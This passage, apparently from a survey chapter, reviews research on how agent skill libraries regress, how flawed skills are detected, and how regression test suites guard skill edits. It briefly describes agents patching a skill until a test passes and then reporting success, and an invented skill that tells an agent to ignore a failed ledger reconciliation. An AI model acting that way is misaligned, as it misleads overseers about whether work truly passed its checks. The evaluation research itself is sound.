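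A library can also make an agent worse without losing any skills. In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) ran agents with and without skills on 94 questions about US Treasury documents and 392 spreadsheet tasks, and counted the tasks that changed from failure to success and from success to failure. Three combinations of model and harness (MiniMax-M2.7 in OpenCode, GPT-5.4-mini in Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code) each did every task once without skills and once with each of three libraries, for a total of 5,832 runs.

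For each combination, a model read the runs done without skills and listed recurring causes of failure. Three skill-writing tools then each turned that list into a library of 3 to 23 skills. One tool came from Anthropic, one came from OpenAI, and Tank and Nama made the third.

Across all the comparisons, the libraries gained 553 tasks and broke 324, so the losses cancelled 59% of the gains. Every library broke at least two tasks that the agent had solved without it. Claude Code's results on the Treasury questions show how this can change a ranking:

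| Tool that wrote the library | Tasks gained | Tasks broken | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | 10 | 2 | +8 |
| Tank and Nama's | 11 | 4 | +7 |
| OpenAI's | 12 | 7 | +5 |

The library that helped the agent solve the fewest new tasks had the best net result because it broke the fewest tasks the agent could already do. The average score reflects this net result, but it doesn't show when an agent has stopped doing something its users relied on.

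Tank and Nama read the runs behind the 81 losses on the Treasury questions. In 59 of them, the agent followed a skill and took the wrong information from its source, which Tank and Nama call grounding displacement. One question asked for the difference in public-works spending between 1934 and 1946, in millions of dollars. Without skills, MiniMax-M2.7 read 549 and 407 and correctly answered 142. With a skill for navigating the documents, it subtracted correctly but read 949 instead of 549, so it answered 542.

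In 14 losses, the agent never opened a skill. It had seen only the short descriptions that the harness loads at the start, and these seem to have been enough to change its answer. When asked for an average customs-duty rate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered 37.708% without skills. With each of the three libraries present, it answered 38.757% without opening a skill. Two of the descriptions contained the words "revised" and "customs", and Tank and Nama suspect that these led the agent to use different figures. They call this effect osmosis. It can also help. On the spreadsheet tasks, MiniMax-M2.7 rarely opened a skill but solved dozens more tasks when a library was present.

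In the third mechanism, verification displacement, the agent follows a skill's procedure and skips a check it would otherwise have made on its answer. This contributed to only three of the 81 losses, each time together with a misread source. A question about the absolute change in a fund's assets shows what a missing check can look like. The agent answered +4.815% without skills and −4.816% with them, so with skills it got the size right but the sign wrong. Tank and Nama classed this case as a grounding error, which suggests that the categories are hard to separate, and one person assigned all the labels.

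The totals also include some chance results, because each agent attempted each task only once per condition. If an agent solves a task 70% of the time whatever its library contains, two runs will disagree in 42% of cases, and half of those disagreements will look like losses. Some spreadsheet losses came from the grader, which could not calculate certain modern Excel functions and so failed correct formulas. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only three of the 18 net effects stood out clearly from chance, and all three were improvements for Claude Code on spreadsheets. The 59% figure is therefore better read as a count of what happened in these runs than as an estimate of the harm the skills caused.

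Osmosis still matters for maintenance because a bad skill's description can keep affecting an agent's answers if it stays in the startup list, even after a maintainer stops the agent from opening the skill.

### Rewriting without feedback

Agents also rewrite skills to correct them, shorten them or adapt them to new work, often with no test to show whether the new version is better. Nous Research's Hermes Agent, for example, edits its skills without a test by default. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to an expert's skill when a model keeps rewriting it without a test.

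Guo and colleagues tested six models, including the recent GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5. They gave each model the skill and a one-sentence description of its topic, and asked it to identify problems and improve the text. The model kept rewriting its own version for thirty rounds without seeing a task, a run or a score, and then used the result.

On SkillsBench, the average pass rate fell by 7.1 percentage points after one rewrite, by 10.9 after five and by 14.6 after thirty. Every model's pass rate ended up lower, by 10.3 to 23.0 points. On a set of logic questions, thirty rewrites reduced accuracy to what the models achieved without any skill. On medical calculations, accuracy fell to 78.7%, below the 81.1% the models achieved without a skill.

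Guo and colleagues explain the decline by what a model would have written without seeing the expert's skill. Without feedback, a model rewriting a skill can draw only on the existing text and what it already associates with the topic. To identify those associations, they asked each model to write ten skills from the one-sentence topic alone. They split the expert's skill into steps, commands and facts, and counted how many of the ten skills contained each one.

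After thirty rounds, 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten skills had survived, compared with 23.1% of those that appeared in none. In the invented sales skill, a model asked about monthly reports would probably write "check the totals before sending" every time, but it would never write "refunds from the Leeds shop arrive two days late", which only someone who knew the company could know. A model tidying up the text may drop the second line as clutter, and later rewrites then have nothing to recover it from.

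To test whether losing these unusual items caused the decline, Guo and colleagues took the skills after thirty rewrites, removed sentences that conflicted with the original, and restored different groups of lost items. The table shows average scores across the six models.

| Version of the skill | SkillsBench | Logic questions | Medical calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's original | 40.2% | 86.2% | 89.7% |
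| After thirty rewrites | 25.7% | 71.4% | 78.7% |
| Items the model sometimes writes, restored | 30.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Items the model never writes, restored | 34.5% | 80.4% | 83.1% |
| All lost items restored | 35.8% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Restoring the unusual items recovered more performance than restoring the others on every benchmark. Restoring both made little further difference, so the amount of text probably didn't explain the recovery.

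A general comparison of old and new wording may miss this kind of damage, because a skill can lose the one line a task depends on while the rest barely changes. After about five rounds, the skills overall came no closer to what the models would have written, but pass rates kept falling.

Guo and colleagues then left the expert's text unchanged, but marked the items that the model never wrote itself and added an instruction for the agent to follow them as written. This raised the average SkillsBench pass rate by 4.8 points over the unmarked original, with gains of 1.1 to 12.6 points across the six models.

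Thirty untested rewrites is an extreme case, but the first rewrite alone caused almost half of the loss. Feedback can guide an edit, but it covers only the tasks that someone tests, so a rewrite that passes those tests can still drop a line that another task needs.

### Which models gain from maintaining skills?

These losses must be weighed against what an agent gains by updating its library. *ContinualSkillBench* gave agents 100 tasks in each of five fields, in an order meant to let skills from early tasks help with later ones. After each task, the agent saw its score and could add or revise skills. For comparison, the same models did every task from a fresh start.

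All three models scored higher on average when they worked through the tasks in sequence than when they started each task fresh. On a scale from 0 to 1, counting only tasks where both conditions produced a valid answer, GPT-5.3-Codex gained 0.098, GPT-4o gained 0.077 and Claude Opus 4.7 gained 0.058. Opus 4.7 had the highest average score from a fresh start and gained the least, but GPT-4o, by far the weakest model, did not gain the most.

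These gains combine the effect of skills with the effect of remembering earlier tasks and their feedback. Another experiment separated the two effects for GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.7 in law, finance and healthcare. The models averaged 0.469 from a fresh start, 0.585 when they kept their history but could not write skills, and 0.582 when they could do both. For each model, the average effect of maintaining skills was close to zero.

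The results again differed by task, which the average doesn't show. Maintaining skills helped or made no difference when the answer had to match exactly, while history alone usually did better on open-ended questions. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) similarly found that learned skills helped most on tasks with a clear, reusable procedure and could hurt on open-ended ones.

GPT-4o wrote 384 skills across the five fields, and GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 205. Another model, which judged only the text of the skills, gave GPT-4o's skills an average quality score of 5.68 and GPT-5.3-Codex's 7.94. GPT-4o tended to save notes about single tasks instead of combining them into general procedures, so it had more files to search and maintain.

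*ContinualSkillBench* presents each task only once, so its scores measure whether experience helped with later tasks, but not whether the agent could still do the earlier ones. Measuring that backward transfer would require retesting the agent on the old tasks with its final library.

### What can be restored

Forgetting is easier to repair when it happens in a skill library than when it happens in a model's weights. If a maintainer has kept the old version of a skill, copying it back restores its exact text, and the model that reads it hasn't changed. The maintainer can also undo one bad edit and keep the good ones made since.

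Overwriting a weight erases its earlier value. A developer who saved a copy of the whole network before training can restore it, but this also discards everything the network learned afterwards. Developers usually can't restore the weights for just one task, because many tasks share the same weights.

The advantage disappears if the system deletes old versions when it edits or replaces a skill. Reconstructing a lost skill from fragments is a poor substitute. When Guo and colleagues put every lost item back into the rewritten skills, the pass rate on SkillsBench reached 35.8%, compared with 40.2% for the original skills. Even if the maintainer restores an exact copy, other skills in the library may have changed, and their descriptions can affect how the agent uses the restored skill. The maintainer therefore needs to run the old tasks again after restoring the file.

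## How can a flawed skill be found?

An agent that fails a task after loading a skill might have failed without it. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, list other possible causes: the task may be too hard for the model, the test may be too narrow, the environment may be faulty, or the run may have failed by chance. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) adds that a skill can fail because retrieval picked it for the wrong task or the agent followed it too rigidly. A success is just as hard to interpret, since the agent may have ignored the skill or worked around a mistake in it.

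A maintainer can look for flawed skills in four main ways, and each one misses something:

| Evidence | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with and without the skill | Anything that changes the score | Harm that the score doesn't measure |
| A model's reading of past runs | Mistakes visible in the record of a run | Mistakes the model misjudges or isn't asked about |
| Checks replayed from past successes | Details that no longer match the environment | Procedures that were wrong from the start |
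| The library's files and logs | Duplicates, missing parts and mismatched formats | Wrong instructions in a well-formed file |

### Running tasks with and without the skill

Dong and colleagues kept the task, test, model, harness and starting files the same and changed only the skill. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenCode on SkillsBench and on a set of software-engineering tasks, using the benchmarks' own skills and similar ones from public sites. If the agent failed with one skill but passed without it or with a similar one, they counted this as a functional failure. If both runs passed but one skill made the agent use more tokens and more time, and at least one of the two more than doubled, they counted this as an efficiency regression.

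The automatic comparison flagged 70 cases in which the agent failed with a skill and passed without one. Only 38 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, unclear cases and likely faults in the tests. Their final set, which also includes comparisons between similar skills, has 125 functional failures and 182 efficiency regressions.

Few of the harmful skills were obviously irrelevant. In 86 of the 125 functional failures, the skill suited the topic, but the agent left out something the task required or implemented it incorrectly. Excessive checking caused 67 of the efficiency regressions. But extra time alone is a poor sign of a flaw, because useful checks also take time. A maintainer who looked only at time would count skipping the reconciliation check in the sales example as an improvement.

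The two trajectories can also show why a skill did harm. Li and colleagues compared such pairs and found three tasks on which the agent, following the skill, used a tool or format that it then couldn't debug. Scores on those tasks fell by 3.7 to 7.4 points.

One pair of runs is weak evidence, because results vary by chance. When Guo and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-Luna on their SkillsBench tasks for 16 rounds with the experts' original skills, the pass rate averaged 39.9%, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points between rounds. The 13-point loss from thirty rewrites was large enough to appear in all 16 rounds, but a loss of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed in a single round.

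*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reports a similar test, in which an agent ran 50 times with the same saved skills. On tasks close to the ones the skills came from, the agent beat the baseline in 43 runs and did worse in seven, so a maintainer who ran the test once would have had about a one-in-seven chance of getting the wrong answer. On less similar tasks, it did worse than the baseline in 48 of the 50 runs. The result therefore depends heavily on which tasks the maintainer picks.

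### Why the sales report skill looks useful

Suppose a maintainer tests the invented sales report skill on 50 past months, using a copy of the company's systems. The agent prepares each report once with the skill and once without it. The scorer passes 45 of the 50 reports made with the skill and 35 of those made without it, so the gain is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20.

The uncertainty in this gain comes from the standard error of the difference between two proportions:

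standard error = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.077

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gain, from about 0.05 to about 0.35. The whole interval is above zero, so the skill helps by the usual statistical standard.

Suppose the sales total matched the ledger in 35 of those months and differed in the other 15. Without the skill, the agent sends the 35 matching reports on time but misses the deadline in the other months because it stops to investigate the difference. With the skill, it also sends 10 of the 15 mismatched reports on time, so the entire gain comes from reports with unreconciled figures.

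Running more tests would make this worse. With 500 months and the same pass rates, the interval would narrow to between 0.15 and 0.25, and the maintainer would be even more confident in a flawed skill. The scorer has to change first. If it also failed any report whose total didn't match the ledger, the agent would pass 35 months with the skill and 35 without it, for a gain of zero. That still wouldn't show that the skill is harmful, because the scorer would count ten false reports and ten late ones as equally bad. The gain is also zero when a model no longer needs the skill, as *Beyond Gain* (2026) notes.

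### Removing one skill at a time

The sales test involved a single skill, but an agent often loads several for one task. *SkillBrew* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of each one with a leave-one-out comparison. The agent first attempts a task with up to three retrieved skills. The system then repeats the task once for each skill, leaving out only that skill.

Each pair of runs falls into one of four groups:

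| With the skill | Without it | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | Passed | The skill hurt |
| Passed | Failed | The skill helped |
| Failed | Failed | Unchanged, and the cause is unclear |
| Passed | Passed | Unchanged, though one run may have been shorter |

GPT-5.4 reads all the pairs for one skill and decides whether to keep, rewrite or remove it. It is instructed to rewrite a skill when the harmful cases trace back to one sentence that an edit could fix, and to remove a skill when its basic idea is wrong or it does nothing useful. Removal needs stronger evidence because the system cannot restore a removed skill. A few scattered failures among many unchanged runs do not count as a pattern.

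The system then combines the proposed edits into several candidate libraries and tests them, along with the existing library, on separate tasks. It compares the libraries mainly by the average leave-one-out effect of their skills. When the results are close, it ranks a library higher if its skills differ from one another and are retrieved often. If no candidate does better than the existing library, the system keeps the existing one.

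Hu and colleagues tested SkillBrew on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table shows the share of tasks that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, completed when SkillBrew was limited to certain kinds of edit.

| Edits allowed | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No library | 31.2% | 19.5% |
| Add | 47.0% | 26.4% |
| Add and remove | 48.3% | 34.5% |
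| Add and rewrite | 53.5% | 37.6% |
| Add, rewrite and remove | 59.0% | 38.4% |

Rewriting flawed skills helped more than removing them on both benchmarks. Hu and colleagues explain that most of the skills flagged as flawed were partly right, so removing them also discarded useful advice.

The leave-one-out effect worked poorly as the only criterion for choosing a library. When the system ignored variety and retrieval, it completed 45.8% of the ALFWorld tasks, slightly fewer than when it only added skills. On WebShop it completed 28.4%, only two points more than when it only added skills.

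The comparison also depends on the model. GPT-4o completed 88.1% of the ALFWorld tasks with a library edited using its own runs, but 78.4% with one edited for the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B completed 60.4% with its own library and 53.7% with GPT-4o's. So a maintainer who changes the agent's model should repeat the comparison.

These repeated runs take a lot of compute. On ALFWorld, judging the skills used in 200 tasks takes up to 600 extra runs per round, before the system tests any candidate library. SkillBrew saves the result of every run and reuses it when the same task recurs with the same skills. From the second round on, saved results replaced more than 60% of the runs it needed.

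### The attribution problem

Even with paired runs, it can be hard to tell which skill caused a result. Suppose two skills both contain the company's rule for refunds, and the agent can't pass without that rule. If the maintainer removes either skill, the agent still passes by using the other. Leave-one-out gives both skills an effect of zero, but removing both would make the agent fail. This is the same problem as Smyth and Keane's support cases, which a system can delete safely only as long as one remains.

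Skills can also work separately but fail together. Suppose the order database stores amounts in pence. One skill converts them to pounds when it exports them, and another divides every amount by 100 when it fills in the report. Either skill alone gives the right total, but using both makes it a hundred times too small. Removing either one fixes the report, so leave-one-out testing marks both as harmful. A maintainer who acted on both results would remove two skills when a one-line edit would have fixed the problem.

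Testing every combination of skills would reveal both problems. For three skills this takes eight runs per task, compared with four for leave-one-out, and for ten skills it takes 1,024.

Ordinary usage logs have a different weakness, because retrieval doesn't assign skills to tasks at random. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 difficult tasks with its refund skill loaded, and 360 of 400 easier tasks without it. The pass rate in the log is 60% with the skill and 90% without it, so the skill appears to lower the pass rate by 30 points. If the maintainer reruns the 100 difficult tasks without the skill and the agent passes only 45, the skill actually raises the pass rate on those tasks by 15 points. The bias can also make a useless skill look excellent if retrieval picks it only for easy tasks.

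Comparing runs on the same tasks removes this bias, but a skill may still help on some tasks and hurt on others. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) therefore keeps a table of each skill's measured effect on each development task. For a new task, the system finds the most similar development tasks and averages each skill's effects on them, giving more weight to closer matches. It then withholds skills with a poor predicted effect unless they are on a protected list. The accuracy of these predictions is limited by how closely the development tasks match the new one.

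### Asking a model to judge a run

Having a model read a trajectory and decide what the skill contributed takes less compute than running the task again. *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first splits each run into subtasks. Each subtask has one objective, one main kind of evidence for whether it succeeded, and at most one skill. The model then attributes the outcome to the skill, the agent's own exploration, the environment or the scoring.

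These judgments control which runs can change the library. A subtask can lead to an edit only if it succeeded and the agent discovered something reusable. If the discovery corrects a skill the agent was following, the system edits that skill. Failed subtasks can still be used for diagnosis but cannot lead directly to an edit. The agent may therefore have to find a way around a bad instruction before the system corrects it.

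Liu and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and let the library grow as the agent worked. They compared the system with a method that turned finished runs into skills without identifying what caused the outcome.

| Model | No skills | Without attribution | SkillsVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51.1% | 53.7% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 51.7% | 47.6% | 52.8% |
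| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 80.7% |

SkillsVote avoided the losses that the simpler method caused with two of the models, but its own gains were small. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5.2 scored lower with SkillsVote (34.0%) than without skills (40.7%). SkillsVote also searches for suitable skills before each task, so these scores depend on more than its attributions and do not measure how often the attributions were correct.

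Dong and colleagues measured accuracy more directly. Their tool, SkillTriage, compares a pair of runs and chooses the cause of the problem from a fixed list. Its choice matched the human label in 111 of the 125 functional failures (88.8%) and 132 of the 182 efficiency regressions (72.5%). But people had already confirmed that a skill caused each of these problems, and the tool had a second run for comparison. Deciding from a single run whether a skill did any harm is harder, and these figures do not measure how well the tool would do that.

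A model that reads trajectories has one advantage over a score, because the skipped reconciliation check appears in the record of every affected run. The model could find it if asked whether the agent had skipped any safeguards. But it may draw the wrong conclusion from the same record if asked only what helped the run succeed, as the evolution method did with the March run.

### Replaying checks after the environment changes

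A skill that passed every comparison can become flawed when the software or data around it changes. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) tested web agents with learned skills on altered versions of websites. Across the methods tested, agents completed 41.0% of tasks on the base version, 35.2% when the changes affected what the agent perceived, and 18.7% when they affected which actions it could carry out. The changes to actions also raised the average number of steps per task from 8.5 to 12.0 and the share of skill calls that failed from 9.8% to 27.6%.

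A maintainer could watch for such trends, but *SoK* (February 2026), a review of research on agent skills, found that current systems mostly had no way to detect them proactively. Many skills are checked only once. For example, the robotics system ASPIRE verifies a skill only when it enters the library, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026).

*When Agent Skills Go Stale* (Soatto, 2026) compared the same skills before and after their environment changed, in four task settings and with two models. Some skills that had helped before the change lowered performance by more than 10 percentage points compared with using no skill, or raised the cost of a run by nearly 40%. In other cases the agent still succeeded but saved less effort than before. The effect depended on which details were out of date and whether the agent could compensate by checking its current surroundings.

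Soatto's remedy, selective maintenance, replays checks from earlier successful runs without calling a model again. If the results differ, the system works out whether the difference conflicts with anything stored in the skill. If it does, the system repairs only the affected part and tests the update. It rebuilds the skill if a local repair isn't enough. In the invented company, a saved check might confirm that a query to the ledger returns a column called "total". After a move to new accounting software, the query would fail, and the system could update that instruction while keeping the report template and the delivery steps.

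This raised accuracy by up to 67 percentage points and cut the number of steps by up to 37%, compared with continuing to use the outdated skills. Both figures are the largest improvements observed, not averages. Because the baseline kept using the outdated skills, withholding them alone might have produced part of the improvement.

The system receives no description of what changed, so the method is useful when a supplier updates its software without notice. Other tests give the agent more help, such as the benchmark in *Agent Skills Under Change* (2026), which supplies the old skill and a description of each change. Updating skills can be difficult even when the changes are on record. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that the best of six agents scored 69.7% at updating skills in *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026), which covers 105 software releases that each made some skills outdated. The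 measure penalizes both misses and false alarms.

Replaying old checks can mislead when the definition of a correct result has changed. *Skill-V* (2026), which also relies on past trajectories, acknowledges this limit. If the company decided to report sales without tax, a check saved under the old policy would reject the correct total and accept the wrong one. Replaying also assumes that the earlier success was sound. The March run of the sales report skipped the reconciliation check, so a maintainer who replayed checks from that run would find nothing wrong with the skill.

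### Inspecting files and logs

A maintainer can find some flaws without running any tasks. Song, Pu and Zhao (2026), in *SkillOps*, describe each skill as a contract that lists what it needs, what it does, what it produces, how to validate the result and how it is known to fail. Their system then gives the skill five scores from 0 to 1:

- **Utility** is the share of recent calls in which the agent used the skill successfully.
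- **Redundancy** is higher when the skill belongs to a larger group of near-duplicates.
- **Compatibility** is the share of its links to other skills in which one skill's output fits the next one's input.
- **Failure risk** is how often it has failed.
- **Validation gap** is 1 if it has no way to check its output and 0 if it has one.

SkillOps has a repair for each problem. It merges duplicates, restores missing files, adds a check where none exists and inserts a converter between skills whose formats don't match. It retires a skill with low utility only if the library contains a duplicate of it, which protects rarely used skills that have no substitute. Most repairs follow fixed rules, and processing a library of 2,000 skills cost less than one cent.

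Song and colleagues tested seven agents with the same library of 200 skills before and after its maintenance. Each agent attempted ALFWorld tasks 555 times in each condition.

| How the agent uses the library | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword and similarity search | 38.2% | 41.1% | +2.9 |
| Repairs skills during the task | 41.3% | 43.8% | +2.5 |
| Similarity search | 32.3% | 33.4% | +1.1 |
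| Keyword search | 41.8% | 42.8% | +1.0 |
| Follows links between skills | 42.8% | 43.6% | +0.8 |
| A model ranks the skills | 49.8% | 50.3% | +0.5 |
| Reads the whole library | 11.9% | 11.9% | 0.0 |

Maintenance helped most where search had been returning duplicates or damaged skills. It did little for the agent that used a model to rank skills, perhaps because the model already filtered out the bad ones. A change of 0.5 points amounts to about three of the 555 attempts.

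Song and colleagues also warn that maintenance may conflict with agents that repair skills for themselves. They tested one such agent, SkillWeaver, which completed more tasks after maintenance but used about 0.5% more tokens with libraries of 1,000 and 2,000 skills. They suggest it requested extra context when the damaged skills it would normally have repaired were gone. But it used about 3.6% fewer tokens with 500 and 1,500 skills, so the evidence for a conflict is weak.

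In these experiments, the researchers planted flaws in the larger libraries, such as duplicates, outdated references, missing files and mismatched formats. Many of these leave signs that SkillOps' rules look for. None of them was a plausible instruction to do something harmful. The utility and failure scores come from past runs, so they have the same bias as usage logs. A good skill that the agent uses only on hard tasks can therefore look risky.

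The sales report skill would pass this inspection easily. Suppose 90% of its recent uses succeeded, it has no duplicates and its output fits every skill that uses it. Its file names a reconciliation script, so it counts as having no validation gap, even though the next line tells the agent to ignore a failed comparison. SkillOps reverses the scores where a high value is bad and then averages all five, which gives the skill (0.9 + 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 1) / 5 = 0.96 out of 1.

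## How are regression tests written for a skill?

SkillOps could give the sales report skill 0.96 because it never compared what the agent did with what the agent should have done. A regression test makes that comparison for one task by giving the agent a fixed input, running the agent with the skill and checking the result against a stated requirement.

Few skills come with tests. The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit in which only 9% of generated skill packages had a folder of tests.

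### What software testing offers

Every test needs an oracle, which is whatever decides whether a result is right. For a script that adds up orders, the oracle can be a known total. A written summary has no single correct version, so its oracle may be a person, another model or a property that all good summaries share. Some oracles compare two runs. If someone adds a £50 order to the database, the reported total should rise by £50, whatever it was before. Programmers call this metamorphic testing. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) names it as a useful basis for testing agents, whose exact output varies from run to run.

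The agent that runs a skill is a poor judge of whether the skill passed its test. *AEVAL* (2026) warns that the agent will retry, change settings or patch the skill until something works, and then truthfully report a success. The result measures the agent's debugging ability rather than the skill's quality.

Large programs have thousands of tests, so programmers usually rerun only those that exercise the code they changed. For skills, the nearest equivalent is to rerun the tasks that loaded the edited skill. This misses some effects, since Tank and Nama found that some answers changed even when the agent had seen only a skill's description. A maintainer therefore needs to rerun more tests after editing a description than after editing a script.

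Mutation testing measures how well the tests catch faults. A programmer adds small faults to the program, one at a time, and counts how many make at least one test fail. If the tests catch 45 of 60 faulty versions, the mutation score is 75%, and the other 15 point to behaviour that no test checks. In the sales skill, the programmer could deliberately remove the ledger comparison or make the skill export the wrong month. Tests that check only whether the report exists would miss both.

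*Skill Coverage* (2026) proposes a simpler measure, the share of the behaviours described in a skill's file that appear in the test runs. It keeps this separate from whether the tests pass, because an agent can pass a test without following the relevant instruction.

### Tests that fail by chance

A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others even though the program hasn't changed. *AgentAssay* (2026) cites research attributing 2% to 16% of test failures in large software projects to flakiness. Programmers usually treat a flaky test as a defect and fix it. When a language model carries out the procedure, some variation is normal, so the testing method has to allow for it.

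Suppose an unchanged skill passes each of eight tests 95% of the time. It passes all eight only 66% of the time (0.95⁸), so requiring a perfect score would reject a third of harmless edits. If the agent runs each test three times and takes the majority result, the skill passes all eight about 94% of the time. But a harmful edit that lowers the pass rate on one test from 95% to 70% would still pass that test 78% of the time under the majority rule.

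Running every test many times would solve both problems but use a lot of resources. *AgentAssay* adapts a sequential method, which stops testing once the results are clear enough. COMPOSER used a similar approach when evaluating a planner's rules.

### Building a suite from past runs

*Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives every skill its own regression suite and adds an edit to the library only after it passes that suite. The system wraps around an existing evolution method and does not change the model's weights.

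For each skill, the system keeps up to 64 past runs that retrieved it, chosen at random and including failures. Every 50 rounds, a language model reads these runs and writes eight tests. Each one contains a reworded version of an old task, a condition that the new run must meet, and a label marking it as critical or as a warning. The conditions are of three kinds, shown here with invented examples for a sales skill:

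| Kind of test | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The answer in a run that passed | January's total is £84,210 |
| Trace | The steps of a past run | The agent removes duplicate orders before adding up the total |
| Negative | A mistake in a run that failed | The agent does not count cancelled orders |

A program checks the condition where it can. For free-text answers, the system takes the majority of five votes from a panel of three models. The panel agreed with human judgments on 86% of 400 items.

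Yi and colleagues use a search skill to show why trace tests are needed. The skill removes duplicate passages before ranking the rest. An edit adds a better ranking method but drops the removal step. If a test question retrieves no duplicates, the answer stays the same and the outcome test passes. The trace test fails on a question that does retrieve duplicates, because the step is missing.

Rewording the tasks also matters. With an alternative suite that stored old inputs and required identical answers, 97.2% of the stored tests passed, but only 71.0% of hidden, reworded versions did. With the full system, the rates were 96.1% and 90.3%. In a separate comparison, removing the negative tests raised the loss on old tasks from 7.3 to 11.4 points, a larger increase than removing the rewording caused.

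### Judging a proposed change

When the evolution method proposes an edit, the agent runs all eight tests with the new version, and the system then does one of three things:

1. If every test passes, it commits the edit, which becomes the current version.
2. If more than half of the eight tests are critical ones that failed, it rolls back to the previous version at once.
3. In all other cases, it sends the evolution method the failing inputs, what the tests required and what the agent did. The evolution method revises the edit and the agent runs the same tests again. After three unsuccessful repairs, the previous version stays.

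A candidate gets a chance at repair if it fails three critical tests, but not if it fails five. Failed warning-level tests must also be fixed, because a candidate has to pass every test to enter the library.

The suite stays frozen throughout this process. If a model wrote fresh tests for each candidate, it could take the candidate's new behaviour as the standard and write tests that the candidate was bound to pass. Yi and colleagues compared three ways of producing the tests during repair and counted how many accepted versions did worse on separate old tasks:

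| Tests used during repair | Worse, among versions accepted after repair | Worse, among all accepted versions |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen suite | 9% | 6.0% |
| Rewritten from past runs at each attempt | 13% | 6.8% |
| Written for the candidate | 24% | 8.9% |

The difference between 9% and 24% applies only to versions that needed repair. Most candidates pass the first time, so across all accepted versions the difference is about three percentage points.

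Merges and deletions have their own rules:

| Proposed change | Tests it must pass | Accepted at once | Sent for repair | Rejected at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | The skill's own | 69% | 21% | 10% |
| Merge | Those of both skills | 61% | 24% | 15% |
| Deletion | The deleted skill's, run with the remaining library | 66% | 14% | 20% |
| Addition | None | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The deletion rule uses an experiment to determine what can be safely deleted, which Smyth and Keane tried to work out from their case library. The rule would keep a skill that held the only record of how a company codes its refunds, even if it was rarely used, because its tests would fail without it.

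This scheme can't test additions, which make up 18% of proposals, because a new skill has no past runs to build tests from. The skill enters the library untested, and its first test suite comes from runs in which the agent was already following it.

### How well the tests protect old abilities

Yi and colleagues added their system to four evolution methods (EvoSkill, SkillRL, SkillOS and ALITA-G) and tested it on three benchmarks, which cover a long sequence of agent tasks, difficult search questions and office documents. The agent, running on GPT-5.1, built a library from old tasks and changed it over 600 to 1,000 rounds of new tasks. Retained accuracy is the agent's final score on 400 to 500 old tasks that the system had held back, and adaptation accuracy is its score on the new kind of task.

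In all twelve combinations, retained accuracy was higher with the tests than without them, by 8.3 to 11.4 points. Adaptation accuracy was 0.8 to 1.5 points lower. On average, capability erosion (the loss on old tasks) fell from 13.9 points to 5.0. With SkillRL on the agent tasks, the researchers also compared other ways of protecting old abilities:

| Method | Loss on old tasks (points) | Accuracy on new tasks |
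|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.7 | 62.4% |
| Replaying stored old tasks | 13.1 | 58.5% |
| Yu and colleagues' penalty on change, mild | 11.2 | 56.6% |
| Yu and colleagues' penalty on change, strong | 7.9 | 49.1% |
| Regression suites | 7.3 | 60.9% |

The penalty restrains good and bad edits alike, so strengthening it makes the agent learn much less, whereas the test suites stop particular edits. Most of the protection comes from the tests, since a version that could accept or reject edits but not repair them still held the loss to 7.6 points. But it rejected twice as many proposed edits, and accuracy on new tasks dropped to 57.7%.

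In this setting, the tests added 14.0% to the running time. Across all twelve combinations, they added between 11.4% and 16.4%. Writing eight new tests for every update protected old tasks just as well (a loss of 7.1 points) but added 23.1%, so the main advantage of keeping the tests is a shorter running time.

It also helps if a different model writes the tests. The sum of retained and adaptation accuracy was 119.9 when Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the tests for GPT-5.1, and 115.2 when GPT-5.1 wrote its own. The same pattern held for all five models tested, perhaps because a model tends to write tests for things it already does well.

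Yi and colleagues then used a form of mutation testing on the whole system, with 300 harmful edits and 300 harmless or useful ones. The system let through 11% of the harmful edits and wrongly blocked 8% of the others. It was weakest on edits that made a skill too narrow, missing 14% of them. One edit it missed restricted a skill to a single customer's ID, and none of the eight tests involved another customer.

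Planted faults may be easier to catch than real ones, so the researchers also replayed 204 changes people had made to skills in a public repository. Of the 171 changes the system would have accepted immediately, 7.0% later needed a fix because they had broken something, compared with 43.8% of the 16 it would have rejected. The rejected group is small, but the difference suggests that the tests catch real problems. They would also have blocked nine changes that did not later need a fix.

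The tests can also help people review edits. Eighteen graduate students in software engineering judged whether proposed edits were harmful. They were right 54.8% of the time when they saw only the changed text and 84.6% when they also saw the test suite, and their median time fell from 95 seconds to 61.

### What the coverage bound guarantees

Under certain assumptions, the share of old tasks that a suite covers limits the damage an accepted edit can do. Suppose 100 old tasks depend on a skill, each with a score between 0 and 1. The suite covers 86 of them, in the strong sense that if the tests pass, the scores on those tasks cannot fall. Those 86 tasks lose nothing, and each of the other 14 can lose at most 1. The total loss is therefore at most 14, and the average over all 100 tasks is at most 0.14. In general:

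average loss ≤ 1 − coverage

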